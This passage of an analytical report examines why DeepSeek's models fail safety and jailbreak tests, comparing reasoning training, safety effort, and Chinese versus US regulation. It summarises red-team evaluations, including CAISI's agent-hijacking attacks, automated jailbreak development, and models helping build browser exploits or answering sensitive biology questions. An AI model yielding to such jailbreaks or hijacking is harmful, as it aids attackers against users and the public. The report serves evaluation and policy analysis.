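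Neither project shows that the gains would survive new attacks. Testing this would require jailbreaks developed specifically for the retrained models. When CAISI developed hijacking attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded far more often than existing ones. DeepSeek-R1-Safe already failed on 60% of disguised requests, so a determined attacker would probably succeed even more often.

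So DeepSeek could probably have improved R1's refusals of plain harmful requests with little effort, but these experiments don't show that making it resist jailbreaks would also have been easy. V4 Pro refuses direct harmful requests but is vulnerable to jailbreaks, as one would expect if DeepSeek had done only the easy part of the work. But Google's Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, so it is not unique to DeepSeek.

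### Low effort or reasoning training

If reasoning training caused R1's poor safety results, V3 should refuse harmful requests about as well as other chat models do. If DeepSeek neglected safety in general, V3 should do unusually badly too.

In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, V3 without its filter did only slightly worse than GPT-4o, while R1 did far worse, which favours the reasoning explanation. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that V3 failed on more of the direct requests than two much smaller models, and in the largest test by Zhou and colleagues V3 did worse than R1. Weak safety training could explain why V3 did badly on these last two tests, but extra reasoning training cannot.

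If DeepSeek neglected safety, we would also expect known weaknesses to last until it decided to fix them. DeepSeek released R1-0528 four months after Cisco published its jailbreak results, and CAISI found the new model still easy to jailbreak. The jailbreak that carried over from V3.2 to V4 Pro is another example. The reasoning explanation doesn't cover how quickly DeepSeek would respond to a published attack. But a slow response could also mean that the problem was hard, and NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model.

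Testers could also compare the two explanations by running the same jailbreaks on V3.1 or V4 Pro with reasoning on and off. If the written chain of thought makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, turning reasoning off should reduce unsafe answers, as it did in Qwen3. If DeepSeek's safety training was inadequate, both modes should be similarly unsafe.

Both explanations can be true if reasoning training left R1 needing more safety training than V3 did and DeepSeek did not provide it. Retraining R1 on requests about weapons and cybercrime, then testing it with new jailbreaks, would show how much more safety training it needed.

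### Why test scores don't reveal spending

Even if low effort explains part of the gap, the failure rates of DeepSeek's models can't show how much effort it put into safety. Two developers could use the same amount of safety data and get different results because one model had been through more reasoning training. The method matters too. Huang and colleagues found that two sets of safety examples had very different effects on the same model.

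Tests of a downloaded copy of R1 also miss the work DeepSeek put into its filter, which isn't part of the weights. DeepSeek may have decided that the filter was the better investment for its own service. If so, it chose whom to protect rather than refusing to spend anything on safety, though people who ran the weights themselves had much less protection.

A developer can also get a good score with little effort, as Yong and Bach's experiment showed, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the developer put much effort into safety. Better evidence would include the number of people who worked on safety, the hours they spent attacking the model before release, and the results the developer had when it decided to release it. DeepSeek has published none of these for R1.

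The 106,000 labels are the closest thing to a public measure of DeepSeek's effort, but they don't show which harms DeepSeek was trying to prevent. The paper says the labels followed "predefined safety guidelines" without saying how many concerned weapons or hacking. If most were about discrimination or political content, DeepSeek could have put considerable work into safety and still done badly on the tests that CAISI and Cisco ran.

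## The case that Chinese regulation set different priorities

DeepSeek may have aimed much of its safety work at the content that Chinese regulators check. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public must test it and keep it from producing politically and socially forbidden content. The same rules require far less concerning weapons, hacking or what people do with downloaded weights. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek did the safety work its government required, and Western testers tested for other risks.

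### What the rules require

The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. It covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public.

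Article 4 lists what providers must prevent, starting with content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It then covers discrimination, copyright and privacy violations, and harm to people's reputations. The list does not include hacking or weapons. Article 14 requires providers to warn or suspend people who use a service for illegal activities, but it does not require them to train models to refuse to help with those activities.

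Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* gives the details of the assessment and lists 31 risks in five groups. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the document in February 2024, eleven months before R1.

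| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating the rights of others | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
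| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. A separate bank of at least 500 questions tests refusals. It has to cover only the first two groups in the table, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more. The provider also keeps a list of about 10,000 forbidden keywords, focused mainly on the first two groups.

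Weapons and malware appear in one sentence of the general provisions, which directs providers to focus on security risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The sentence sets no test questions or pass mark. Some requests about weapons could count as promoting terrorism or as content that other laws prohibit, so whether a provider includes them in its tests may depend on how careful it is.

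Even a provider that included them could pass with a model that answered every one. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank concern weapons and hacking, and the model answers all 20 while refusing everything else. Its expected refusal rate is

$$1-\frac{20}{500}=0.96$$

which is above the required 95%.

The refusal test doesn't require providers to disguise the questions either. A developer that trained only for this test would get a model that refuses plain requests but complies with jailbreaks, which describes V4 Pro fairly well. It also describes DeepSeek-R1-Safe, Huawei's retrained version of R1.

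In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), based on TC260's document. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which took effect that November. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark, moves the 95% refusal rate to an appendix of reference methods, and adds a duty to monitor user input for adversarial attacks. But neither its main requirements nor its risk list repeats the sentence about malware and weapons. On this point, the standard in force when DeepSeek released V4 Pro was less demanding than the document in force when it released R1.

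### How far the rules reach downloaded weights

Someone who downloads R1 and runs it on a computer in Berlin isn't using a service that the Interim Measures regulate. The national standard does require the provider of a model that runs on a user's own device, such as a phone, to include a safety module with a keyword list and push updates to it. But these rules are written for a model that a company still provides as a service, not for a file on a download site.

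The rules can still affect the weights indirectly. DeepSeek offers its models to the Chinese public through its own app, so those models have to meet the requirements for public services. TC260 defines "model-generated content" as what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so the model has to reach the 90% pass mark without the help of a filter. Chinese companies that build a public service on someone else's model must choose one that has been through the filing process, which gives DeepSeek another reason to comply. Once DeepSeek has trained a model to pass, everyone who downloads it gets the results of that training.

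It is unclear whether R1 met this pass mark without its filter. In DeepSeek's test, the unfiltered model gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the plain questions. That rate would clearly fail TC260's test, but DeepSeek used its own questions and safety standards.

Chinese policy documents began to discuss the dangers of open weights only after R1. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the second version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The second version warns that open models will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its proposed remedies include keeping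 sensitive material about these weapons out of training data.

The framework isn't binding, and it came out eight months after R1. Sheehan and Singer say control over politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They weren't trying to explain jailbreak scores, but their account is close to this explanation's central claim.

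TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster says version 3.0 keeps the second version's basic approach. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as guidance rather than binding law, though regulators may use it as a yardstick. Wen's interviewer said it also sets out prohibited conduct when downloading and using open models.

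An October 2026 proposal from the commerce and science ministries goes further. It would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of controlled exports and require companies to register before exporting them. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek had already registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

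| Document | Date | Binding? | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Yes | Indirect, if the developer also runs a public service in China |
| *Basic Safety Requirements* | February 2024 | Providers follow it when filing | Indirect, through tests of the model's own answers |
| National standard | In force November 2025 | Supports filing and testing | The same |
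| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Describes the risks and suggests assessments |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Gives guidance on downloading and using open models |
| Export controls | Proposed October 2026 | Not as a draft | Would require registration before export |

Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan under which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones closed. One scholar would ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Neither idea had become law as of August 2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the government could have stopped the release of V4, and infers that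 officials didn't consider it an unacceptable risk.

### Political content in the weights

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US reference models did, NIST reports. Chinese rules do control this kind of output. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without a filter, so the answers came from the models themselves.

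Later that year CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, in four languages. It asked politically sensitive questions and calculated the average share of the party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. For Kimi K2 Thinking the share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese, and CAISI calls it the most censored Chinese model it has tested. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so the new scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

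These results show that a Chinese developer's weights can carry political content control abroad, but not how it got there. Developers may have trained the models on approved answers. Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies would support this explanation if true. But the models could also have learned the official view from Chinese text. TC260 tells providers to reject any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, and bars them from using information that the state has blocked. Much of the remaining Chinese text would follow the official line, and a model trained on it would tend to do the same, especially when answering in Chinese. The large difference between Kimi's Chinese and English scores fits this account, though it would also fit deliberate training mostly in Chinese.

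CAISI's score measures agreement, not refusal, and Chinese rules limit refusals. Providers need a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample. A model can easily pass both tests by answering such questions with the official account. Training it to do so teaches it what to say about Chinese politics but gives it little practice in declining requests for malware.

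### Whether DeepSeek's results follow the rules

If regulation directed DeepSeek's safety work, its models should do best on the subjects that regulators test. R1's results partly fit this. It gave almost no harmful replies to China Unicom's risky questions in Chinese, which correspond to the first two groups on TC260's list. But it failed on 30% of the direct requests in English in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which covered subjects such as weapons and cybercrime. The tests used different questions and judges, but the gap in results is very large.

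Other results don't fit this explanation. China Unicom's retraining raised R1's accuracy at recognising incitement to separatism by 72 points, so its accuracy can't have been above 28% before. Separatism is one of the first things Chinese law requires providers to prevent. Also, in DeepSeek's in-house test, V3 without a filter did slightly worse on discrimination than on illegal behaviour. If DeepSeek had trained mainly for the Chinese rules, V3 should have done better on discrimination.

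DeepSeek's later models also refuse things that the rules barely mention. V4 Pro declined every direct request about weapons and cyberattacks in FAR.AI's test, although the national standard has no test questions on either subject. DeepSeek must have had some other reason to train those refusals.

Regulation also can't explain the difference between V3 and R1, because DeepSeek released both within a month, under the same rules.

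### Other Chinese models

All Chinese companies that offer their models to the public in China work under these rules, so comparing their models is a good way to test whether the rules explain R1's weaker safety results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did about as well as GPT-4o against DeepSeek's jailbreaks, and far better than R1. Qwen2.5 came out before R1, so a later change in Chinese policy can't explain the difference.

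The most detailed results are for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested in July 2026. To test hijacking, CAISI set up agents with simulated email, calendars and documents, and tried to make them carry out four malicious tasks. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, task and type of data. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed US models, though this part covered only one malicious task.

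GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, both with and without a public jailbreak. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful jailbreak might not have helped an attacker much. CAISI calls the model "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks.

GLM-5.2 did worse on two other tests. In the first, CAISI gave it ten tasks that each involved building a working attack on a vulnerable version of the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model never refused, over as many as 300 messages per task. CAISI concludes that its safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Refusing isn't always right, because security researchers build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is. But GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so its help could be useful to an attacker.

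In the second, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the US models, and in more detail. The US models had their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 had none, so the filters may explain part of this difference. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

| Test | GLM-5.2 against other Chinese open-weight models | GLM-5.2 against US models |
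|---|---|---|
| Newly developed hijacking attacks | Withstood more attempts | Withstood fewer attempts |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer | Answered more |

Qwen2.5 and GLM-5.2 rule out the strongest version of the explanation, that Chinese rules are enough to make a model easy to misuse. Alibaba and Z.ai worked under much the same rules as DeepSeek but trained better refusals than DeepSeek did for R1. The rules also don't easily explain GLM-5.2's mixed results. They set no tests for hacking or biology, yet the model refused openly malicious requests in one and often answered sensitive questions in the other. Z.ai's own choices are a more likely reason.

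A weaker version of the argument could still be true. If the rules don't require models to refuse requests about weapons and hacking, each company decides how much work to do on those refusals, and some will do little. Chinese models would then vary widely in how often they refuse such requests, and might refuse fewer on average than US models. The biology results fit this, since every Chinese model CAISI tested answered more questions than the US models did.

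Cisco's later comparison of eight open-weight models, probably tested without filters, allows a rough check of whether Chinese models do worse on average. Attacks using a single message succeeded an average of 12.7% of the time against the three Chinese models and 13.3% against the five Western ones. With several messages, the averages were 71% and 60%. The Chinese models did worse on this second test, as expected, but the rates for the Western models alone ranged from 26% to 93%, so eight models are too few to show that the developer's country mattered.

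### What US law required

Testing this explanation requires comparing Chinese law with US law. If the law is the reason US models refuse more, US developers should have had a legal duty that DeepSeek did not have.

In early 2025, no US federal statute required developers to train models to refuse requests about weapons or hacking, or to test whether they did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but it did not specify what a model had to refuse. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

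The Commerce Department issued another rule that month that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models. According to Cheung and Wang, it did not cover weights a developer had already published, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. The rule concerned who could obtain a model's weights and would not have changed how a model responded to a harmful request.

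California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't set a refusal rate. It took effect in January 2026, so it wasn't in force when CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5, Opus 4 and other US models in September 2025.

China had the stricter law on paper, because it required assessments and a set refusal rate, while the US at the time required neither. US developers who trained their models to strongly refuse requests about weapons did so for other reasons, perhaps including fear of lawsuits or the expectation of future laws.

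Many US companies had made voluntary commitments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers publish policies for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none from mainland China. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) names a framework for each of five Western developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

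*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation has begun to use these policies as a point of reference, so in this case company practice came before the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that some of its internal practices still went beyond what the law required.

Voluntary policies don't fully explain the gap either. The institute's table lists no published framework for Z.ai, yet the company's GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. US models also performed very differently from one another under the same law, as o1-preview and Llama 3.1 did in Cisco's first test.

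Chinese law could still have affected DeepSeek by taking up its staff's time. US companies were free under US law to choose which harms to work on first, but Chinese law set some of those priorities. A provider in China has to write thousands of test questions, update them every month, keep its keyword list current and employ people to monitor the service. That might have left a small company with few people to work on weapons and hacking. A breakdown of DeepSeek's safety labels by subject would help show whether this happened.
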